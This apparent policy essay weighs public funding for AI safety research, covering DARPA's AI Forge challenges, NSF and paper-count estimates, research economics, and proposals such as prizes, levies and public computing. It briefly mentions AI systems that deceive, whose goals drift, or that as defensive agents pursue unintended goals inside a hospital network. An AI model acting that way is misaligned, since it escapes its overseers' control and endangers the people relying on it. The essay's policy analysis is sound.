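Although the challenges are written in military terms, they cover a good deal of alignment research. They include training objectives that fail to capture what people wanted, and models that learn a goal that works in training but fails in new situations. Others concern deception, agents whose goals drift, and the supervision of AI that knows more than the experts checking it. A researcher worried about AI escaping human control could propose much the same project to AI Forge as to the Alignment Project.

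This wording also gives safeguards a customer, which assurance research has often lacked. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors for AI Forge, including the Army, Navy and Air Force. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a repost of Marge's letter to researchers on the forum LessWrong, adds a note welcoming the program as a crucial step toward getting alignment research used in government and the military.

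DARPA treats the operator's intent as the standard of correct behavior, but a perfectly controllable system could still do great harm in the wrong hands. None of the 15 challenges addresses what a system should do when an operator gives an unlawful order, how it should weigh the interests of other people its actions affect, or which systems the government shouldn't use at all.

One challenge goes further and assumes that systems that keep learning after deployment are worth using, even though an enemy could corrupt them by feeding them bad data. DARPA's position is that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so the task is to make such systems secure. A team that found they couldn't be secured would have done valuable assurance research, but its finding would slow adoption.

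### The position at the end of 2026

Universities sent DARPA nearly 130 responses to its June request for information, describing their expertise and interests. By August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, and its *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first round of proposals as closed.

DARPA's request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, with "several" awards expected each year. The first round capped funding at $1.5 million per project, not counting cloud computing. At $200,000 per researcher, that would pay for seven or eight people for a year, more than an average grant from NSF's safety program or the Alignment Project would support. The program as a whole may still be small. Five projects at the cap would cost $7.5 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's first round.

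DARPA has already revised the challenges, as it promised to do every six months. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for the second round and a fourth area, assurance.

| Area | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 challenges | 2: predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
| Control | 5 challenges | 3: keeping agents within authorized limits; verifying that they stay steerable as conditions change; controlling AI that does research on its own |
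| Adversarial robustness | 5 challenges | 2: withstanding attackers who adapt; keeping AI secure and available through an attack |
| Assurance | None | 2: checking scientific results that exceed human expertise; keeping the case for trusting a system up to date |

Both challenges described above seem to remain in a new form. Causal interpretability is now mainly about accountability for failures, and part of the work on predictive tests fits under assurance. There is no longer a separate challenge for systems that keep learning.

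DARPA will revise AI Forge's challenges about twice during a one-year project, which should prevent the problem Safeguarded AI had when its plans became outdated within two years. But the revisions will also make results harder to compare over time. Speech researchers made steady progress partly because they could compare scores on similar tests from year to year.

DARPA's launch documents and program page don't include a total budget, an end date, or the names of the eight companies from the workshop. DARPA hasn't announced which companies have joined the forum, what models they will provide, or whether researchers will be able to look inside them. GovSignals' list of participants in August included only government bodies and universities, and didn't identify the members of the governing council.

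The same site listed no active projects in August. DARPA's program page listed no winning teams in October. The site's front page listed none in late November either, and it still had a notice that a new schedule was due on October 23.

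## Whether public money can redirect AI research toward safety

AI Forge is too new to judge by its results, but other evidence can help show what programs like it can achieve. Several groups have tried to estimate how much AI research money went to safety, or how many papers were about it. Economists have also studied how scientists and companies respond when a government pays for particular research, mostly in medicine and defense.

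### Trust in the Pentagon's research budget

For *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020), Konaev, Chahal and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched the research budgets that DARPA and the armed services sent to Congress for fiscal 2020. Of the 2,312 pieces of research described, they counted 287 as related to AI, based on keywords such as "machine learning", and 789 as related to autonomy, based on words such as "unmanned" and "swarm". The word "trust" appeared in 11 of the AI descriptions (4 percent) and 18 of the autonomy descriptions (2 percent).

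Searching project descriptions for a word is a weak way to measure assurance. The search would miss a project to verify neural networks if its description didn't use the word, and it could count a project that made soldiers more comfortable with a machine but did nothing to make the machine reliable. It also gave a small study the same weight as a large program, so it can't show how much money was involved.

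The total is uncertain too. For fiscal 2018 to 2020, the group's figures for AI research add up to between $5.9 billion and $11.6 billion, depending on how broadly it counted. Konaev and colleagues advised readers to treat the sums more as a sign of the Pentagon's priorities than as an accounting of its spending.

### AI Next

In September 2018 DARPA announced a campaign called AI Next, which DARPA's *AI Next* describes as an investment of more than $2 billion in some 50 new and existing programs. Its main areas included reliability and security, more efficient computing, and automating office work such as processing security clearances. The list of areas gives no budget for any of them.

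Most of the money may not have been new. The agency's director, Steven Walker, said the "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" would include all of DARPA's AI investments, or about $400 million a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. Konaev and colleagues' narrowest estimate is that DARPA's AI research already averaged more than $500 million a year in fiscal 2018 to 2020. Their keyword search probably included some projects that had little to do with AI, but the comparison does not suggest a large increase.

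Walker did make assurance one of the plan's three aims. He wanted researchers to analyze how AI systems work internally, partly to provide the performance guarantees that military systems need. DARPA's main program for this at the time was Explainable AI, which at its planned funding rates would account for only 2 to 4 percent of the $2 billion.

### Safety's share of NSF grants

The best estimate in dollars is for NSF. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* randomly sampled 100 grants a year from the agency's computing directorate for fiscal 2018 to 2022. Researchers read each title and abstract, discarded grants that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by main purpose. They counted research on robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy as "trustworthy AI".

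In a typical year, between 10 and 15 percent of the directorate's AI money went to research on trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6 percent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 percent each. Privacy's share rose from under 1 percent to more than 6 percent. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the five-year figure to 18 percent.

Someone mainly worried about AI that pursues the wrong goals would leave out fairness and privacy, which reduces the share to about 8 percent, and not all of that 8 percent would be relevant. But the researchers could not see safety work that applicants described only in the full proposal.

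They found no clear trend in the total, but their samples were too small to rule one out. Suppose 50 of a year's 100 grants were about AI and 12 percent of those were about trustworthiness. The 95 percent margin of error would be about

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 50) = 0.09

or 9 percentage points in either direction. The share could have doubled over the period without the sample reliably showing it.

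NSF was spending about $20 million a year on programs specifically for trustworthy AI, or 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million it spent on AI. Most of the trustworthy AI research it funded therefore seems to have come through general competitions, in which researchers chose their own subjects.

### Federal AI budgets since 2024

The White House reports what each agency spends on AI research. The table uses figures, in millions of dollars, from the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), including the AI portion of programs that agencies list under other headings.

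| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 | −42% |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 | −25% |
| All agencies | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% |

None of this money is listed separately as safety spending. The report names interpretability and "controllability" as research priorities, but it groups them with defense against cyberattacks and gives no total for the group, so anyone who wants to know how much the government spends on AI safety has to estimate it.

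If the 10 to 15 percent share from 2018 to 2022 still holds and applies to the whole agency, NSF spent roughly $89 million to $134 million on trustworthy AI in 2025. The 2026 request would have reduced this to between $52 million and $78 million. That reduction is several times the cost of five AI Forge projects at the program's $1.5 million cap. Cuts to NSF's general AI budget could therefore easily remove more money from trustworthy AI research than a new program with "safety" in its goals adds.

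Congress can depart from the president's budget request. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) reports that Congress gave the five agencies it covers more than the president had requested for 2026. For fiscal 2027, the president then requested a 54.7 percent cut to NSF and a 9 percent cut to the Pentagon's basic research, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

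The 2027 budget request would increase money for testing AI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a rise from $11 million to $28 million for CAISI, partly to speed up the adoption of American AI abroad. The same request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*).

### Safety's share of published papers

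Safety research is easier to measure in papers than in dollars. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up 2 percent of AI research worldwide, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published from 2017 to 2021, 5 percent, or about 8,600, were about safety.

This share was low even under a broad definition. Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* covers any research focused on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions, including work on explainability, bias, user training and AI that works well with people. It excludes most privacy research, which the Federation of American Scientists had counted, and work that only makes a system more accurate, which NSF also excluded in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*.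 The observatory covers only papers in English, so it probably misses much Chinese research. Even so, its *AI safety* shows China's yearly output growing by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 percent for the United States.

AI safety's share of papers is higher at the leading machine learning conferences, even under a narrower definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, published online in 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three of these conferences had accepted since 2019. It counted explainability, reliability and fairness separately and reserved "AI safety" for topics such as misalignment and advanced models. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

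The two counts are consistent. Georgetown's covers earlier years and all of AI, including thousands of papers that apply it to crops or medical scans. The conference count leaves out reports, blog posts and rejected papers, which make up much of the work on misalignment. It also depends on a language model's reading of titles and abstracts.

In the conference data, specialist safety organizations or funders supported 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of 954 from 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no such backer, though some may have had ordinary government grants, which the analysis did not track. If thousands of researchers are moving into safety anyway, a new public fund may pay for work that would have happened without it.

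Researchers aren't moving into all areas of AI safety equally. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, 34 were about scheming and deception, and only 9 were about control, meaning methods for using an AI safely even if it has harmful goals. A fund that wants to pay for something new has a better chance in control than in interpretability, though AI Forge's "control" area includes many topics that the analysis put in other categories.

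### Company spending

Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That is about 68 times the federal government's AI research budget for the year. From 2013 to 2024, the government's AI contracts and grants totaled $20.4 billion.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because investors' money also pays for buildings, sales staff and computers. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, but if they spent 0.1 percent of that investment on it, the total would be $286 million, twice the highest estimate above for NSF.

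Companies also choose different problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4 percent of papers from leading AI companies and 6 percent of those from leading universities dealt with high-stakes risks from systems in use. Universities have little data on how people use deployed models, and larger grants wouldn't solve that problem, because companies may worry about legal liability if they share the data.

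### What it takes to make a scientist change topic

The most relevant economic study is about medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside money for a topic it wants more scientists to study. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Harvard economist Kyle Myers used NIH data to estimate how much such offers change what scientists do.

He measured how far a topic was from a scientist's earlier work by comparing the wording of the scientist's past abstracts with that of the NIH's request. He then looked at who applied, allowing for the size of the award and the likely competition. If scientists apply for distant topics only when the awards are large, the pattern shows how much money it takes to compensate them for switching topics.

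Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. The abstract of a 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that moving a scientist by one standard deviation requires four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The paper calls a shift of that size a "qualitatively small difference". The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, gives the example of a scientist who switches to a vaccine for a different virus but keeps the same research animal and methods. Its summary puts the necessary increase at about 65 percent instead of fourfold. The abstract of the published version gives no dollar figure but still describes the cost of switching as large.

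Scientists' existing interests mattered much more than grant money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that ranking in the top 1 percent for similarity to a topic affected a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as ranking at the 80th percentile. The American Council on Science and Health reports that many scientists also returned to their old subjects when the grant ended.

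Targeted money may still be worth spending. Grants increased the winners' publications by 16 to 24 percent, according to the council's summary, and Myers found that targeted requests may attract more productive scientists, which could make up for the extra cost.

### How many researchers £27 million might move

The Alignment Project's first round can serve as an illustration. Its £27 million is about $36 million. If each researcher needs an extra $1 million a year and stays for two years, the fund could move

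$36 million / ($1 million × 2) = 18 researchers

This assumes that the researchers' existing grants cover their ordinary costs. If the fund had to pay for everything, each researcher would cost more. Under Myers's working-paper estimate, a fourfold increase amounts to an extra $1 million a year, so the original grant must be about $333,000 a year and the new one about $1.33 million.

| | One year | Two years | Three years |
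|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pays only the extra cost | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Fund pays the whole cost | 27 | 14 | 9 |

The institute funded 60 projects. It may have redirected researchers for less money than the NIH did, since a scientist in Myers's data typically runs a medical laboratory with equipment and staff suited to one subject. Someone who works with mathematics or a rented computer can change topics more cheaply. The rapid growth in safety papers at machine learning conferences also suggests that researchers in that field change topics fairly easily.

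The institute had also organized its agenda by discipline, which let applicants keep their methods. The economists Bergemann and Morris kept working on mechanism design and applied it to AI. They needed few new skills, though a comparison of abstracts might place them far from alignment because the vocabulary is different.

A less flattering explanation is that many of the winners were already interested in alignment. With more than 800 applications for 60 grants, an average applicant's expected award was only about £34,000. That is a small reward for abandoning a research program, so many applicants presumably had something suitable in mind already. A fund can still help them by paying for work they couldn't otherwise afford, but it doesn't change the direction of their research much.

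The size of each grant also affects what researchers do with it. In a national survey, American professors said they would use larger grants to expand existing projects and smaller ones to start new projects. If they are right, a fund that wants to bring newcomers into safety research should make many modest awards, while established safety researchers would benefit more from large ones.

### Public research and private innovation

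A government might also influence companies indirectly by paying for research that they later use. Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues studied this in a 2019 paper on NIH grants and patents. Simply comparing subjects that received more money with those that received less would be misleading, because the NIH gives more to promising subjects, which also attract companies. The economists therefore used differences in funding that were unrelated to a subject's promise. These differences arise because an application's chance of winning depends partly on how it compares with others that happen to be before the same committee.

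The economists then traced grants to the papers they produced and to company patents that built on those papers. An additional $10 million in NIH funding led to between two and three more patents. In an early version of the study, more than half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites the NIH's record to argue that federal money for AI assurance would fill a gap left by companies and philanthropists. It says NIH funding increased the number of patents without crowding out private investment. This is good evidence that public research can lead to more innovation by companies, but weaker evidence about safety. Drug companies already want to sell drugs, whereas AI companies may have no similar reason to use methods that expose their products' faults. The patents for diseases other than those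 the NIH meant to target also suggest that research often has uses its funder didn't intend. An interpretability method, for example, could help an engineer make a model more capable.

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied whether government spending on defense research "crowds out" private research or "crowds in" more of it. Public money could replace private money if, for example, a company lets the government pay for work it had planned to do anyway, or it could lead to more private research by making further work more attractive. The economists looked at industries in rich countries and individual companies in France. Defense research spending often changes because of wars and political decisions, so they used those changes to separate the effect of public money from that of an industry's general prospects.

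One study found that public funding crowds in private research. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies increased their own research spending by roughly 4 to 6 percent, depending on the version of the paper. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft did this when they paid half the cost of developing the Pilot's Associate.

That percentage does not apply directly to AI today, because it comes from industries in which the government paid for a much larger share of research. If it did, a 10 percent increase in the federal AI research budget, about $420 million, would add 4 to 6 percent to private AI investment. That is $11 billion to $17 billion, far more than a modest grant program could plausibly cause.

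The result also doesn't show what kind of research the companies did. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* uses similar reasoning to argue that public and private AI research are "complements, not substitutes". If so, general public funding for AI would encourage companies to do more AI research overall, and most of that is capability work. A government that wants more safety research has to pay for it specifically or give companies another reason to do it.

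### Whether assurance speeds up capability

Some people who worry about advanced AI think funding assurance research could make things worse. They argue that banks, hospitals and armies hold back from using AI because they can't tell when it will fail. If assurance research removes that obstacle, these institutions will buy more AI, and developers will spend the revenue on stronger models. Some safety methods also improve the product directly, as training on human ratings did for language models.

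Many supporters of assurance research accept the first part of this argument and consider it a benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* cites a poll in which 32 percent of Americans trusted AI, and predicts that low trust will slow AI adoption. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untested models to market will "scare away" customers. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (2020) says that trust affects whether people will use autonomous systems and accept their recommendations. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a companion to the budget study, concludes that too little research on trust "can stymie progress".

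Preventing accidents could have the same effect. Jason Matheny, speaking for the research organization RAND, told a congressional committee that a major AI accident could end America's lead, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. He meant this as a reason to invest in safety. Hoping for an accident would be a poor policy, but someone who wants AI to develop more slowly could take the same point as a reason not to invest.

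Whether more adoption cancels out the benefit depends on the numbers. Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous vehicles and 2 percent of them have a serious accident each year, which makes 20 accidents. Better assurance halves the rate to 1 percent, and the army responds by buying 2,000 more. It now has 30 accidents a year. In general, total harm falls only if

(growth in use) × (new failure rate / old failure rate) < 1

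Here the result is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, so the fleet as a whole does more damage even though each vehicle is safer. The army may still consider this worthwhile if the vehicles save more lives than they take. That argument is harder to make for a failure nobody could recover from.

The main reply is that the order of discoveries matters, even if all of them are eventually made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, an idea he called differential technological development. A method for detecting deception in a model would be much more useful before companies build a model that can deceive them well than afterward. Assurance research that brings powerful AI forward by a month still helps if it brings the necessary safeguards forward by a year.

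History suggests that safeguards seldom come first unless someone deliberately pays for them early. DARPA started its Assured Autonomy safety program almost 12 years after driverless vehicles first completed its desert race. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives another example from missile defense. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Accidents like these led to decades of investment in testing.

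The evidence that assurance greatly speeds up commercial AI is fairly weak. Private investment in American AI rose from about $109 billion in 2024 to almost $286 billion in 2025, when most Americans did not say they trusted the technology. Companies evidently didn't need good assurance to attract money, so improving it would probably have had little effect on their pace.

The concern is more serious in aviation and the armed services, where officials can refuse to use a system that lacks evidence of safety, so better evidence could get AI into aircraft and weapons sooner. The effect also depends on which assurance research the government funds. A test that some systems fail will delay their deployment, as TrojAI's detectors could have done for sabotaged models. Research into making operators feel more confident causes no such delay, and it could do harm if their confidence isn't justified.

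### Proposals for agency programs and open grants

The New Lines Institute (2026) has proposed one of the largest programs, $1.5 billion over five years for AI in settings where failures are dangerous. The money would go to "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. The institute argues that the most flexible forms of machine learning aren't becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. Federal working groups would develop tests to guide the spending.

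At $300 million a year, this program would nearly double DARPA's AI research budget. Explicit rules would make parts of a system easier to verify, just as HACMS made verification easier by proving components separately. But a five-year commitment to one technical approach is risky when AI is changing so quickly. The program's managers would need as much freedom to change course as ARIA's had when they cancelled the machine learning award.

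In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that NSF create more programs for specific safety problems and spend a significant fraction of its AI budget on them. Reviewers could also consider trustworthiness in every AI proposal, under the existing criterion of broader impacts. This would cost almost nothing, but many applicants already find that criterion unclear, and they might just add a paragraph about trust to a project they had already planned.

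The most important practical objection is that the White House supports AI Forge and a larger CAISI while asking Congress for deep cuts to NSF, which funds much of the university research both depend on. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that philanthropy can't fill such gaps because its funding and scope are too limited.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

A government can also promise to pay for a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. The economist Michael Kremer was a leading advocate of this method for vaccines, and in 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy a pneumonia vaccine for poor countries, so companies knew they would have buyers if they succeeded. A prize works similarly but doesn't guarantee later sales. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has offered $250,000 in prizes for tests that measure safety.

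The vaccine's sponsors could specify what they wanted to buy. A contract for an aligned model is much harder to write, because a developer might produce a model that passes the agreed tests and behaves badly elsewhere. Contracts of this kind suit narrower products, such as a tool that finds planted triggers in models its developer has never seen, which NIST already knows how to score.

Ordinary purchasing may have more influence than either. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion. Much of that may never be spent, and the contracts can run for years. But if the department made 1 percent of it depend on independent evidence of safety, that would be about $900 million, roughly what NSF spends on all its AI research in a year. Kathleen Fisher and her colleagues hoped for contracts of this kind after HACMS.

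A purchasing rule mainly affects companies that want government business. It could also favor large contractors that can afford the paperwork, and a badly chosen test would encourage companies to do only enough to pass it.

### Public computing

Governments can also give researchers computing power instead of money. NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024 to share computing, data and models. In 2025 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill to make the resource permanent.

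Two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, opposed the original plan in 2021, arguing that renting computers from the largest technology companies would strengthen the firms that researchers were supposed to scrutinize. Government-owned machines would partly avoid this problem. If the two national laboratories reserved 5 percent of their proposed $1.2 billion supercomputers for safety research, that share would cost about $60 million to build, more than the Alignment Project's whole first round.

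Public computing is unlikely to redirect researchers toward safety unless some of it is reserved for safety research. It makes every kind of AI research cheaper, so researchers would probably study the same mix of subjects as before. It also doesn't give them access to the internal workings of the strongest commercial models.

### Required company spending

Companies have most of the money, so a government could require them to spend some of it on safety. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 coauthors called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of the federal government's 2025 AI research budget would have been about $1.4 billion. NSF's share, 10 to 15 percent by a broad definition, is well below a third.

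It is difficult to decide what counts as safety research. A company could include most of its pre-sale product testing under Georgetown's definition, but would have to leave out much of its reliability work under the one used for the conference papers. Academic researchers currently have little reason to argue over how their papers are labeled, but a company facing a legal minimum for safety spending could save hundreds of millions of dollars by choosing the right label. Regulators would need auditors who understand the research, and could sensibly start with NSF's rule against counting improvements in accuracy.

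A levy would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to classify companies' internal research. Companies would pay a fixed share of their revenue into a fund controlled by an independent agency. They would lose some influence over which projects get funded, but the agency would still need access to their models. The companies' own researchers also understand those models best, so moving too much of the money away from them would weaken the research.

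### Putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, think policymakers put too much faith in making models safe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for advertising or fraud. Defenses outside the model, such as email filters, are better placed to stop the fraud. They argue that governments should prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents whatever individual models do.

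There is a strong argument for funding defenses against misuse. Criminals can use a model from a developer who ignores every safety method, so alignment research can't protect a hospital from them, but better security can. ARIA moved toward funding such defenses when Nora Ammann revised Safeguarded AI, and the largest share of Britain's latest funding goes to countering biological threats.

Resilience protects less against misaligned AI when defenders depend on AI. A hospital might give AI agents access to nearly everything on its network so they can find and repair weaknesses in its software. If those agents pursued a goal nobody intended, filters at the edge of the network would do little to stop them. Governments could reasonably spend most of their money on resilience while also funding alignment research on the agents used for defense.
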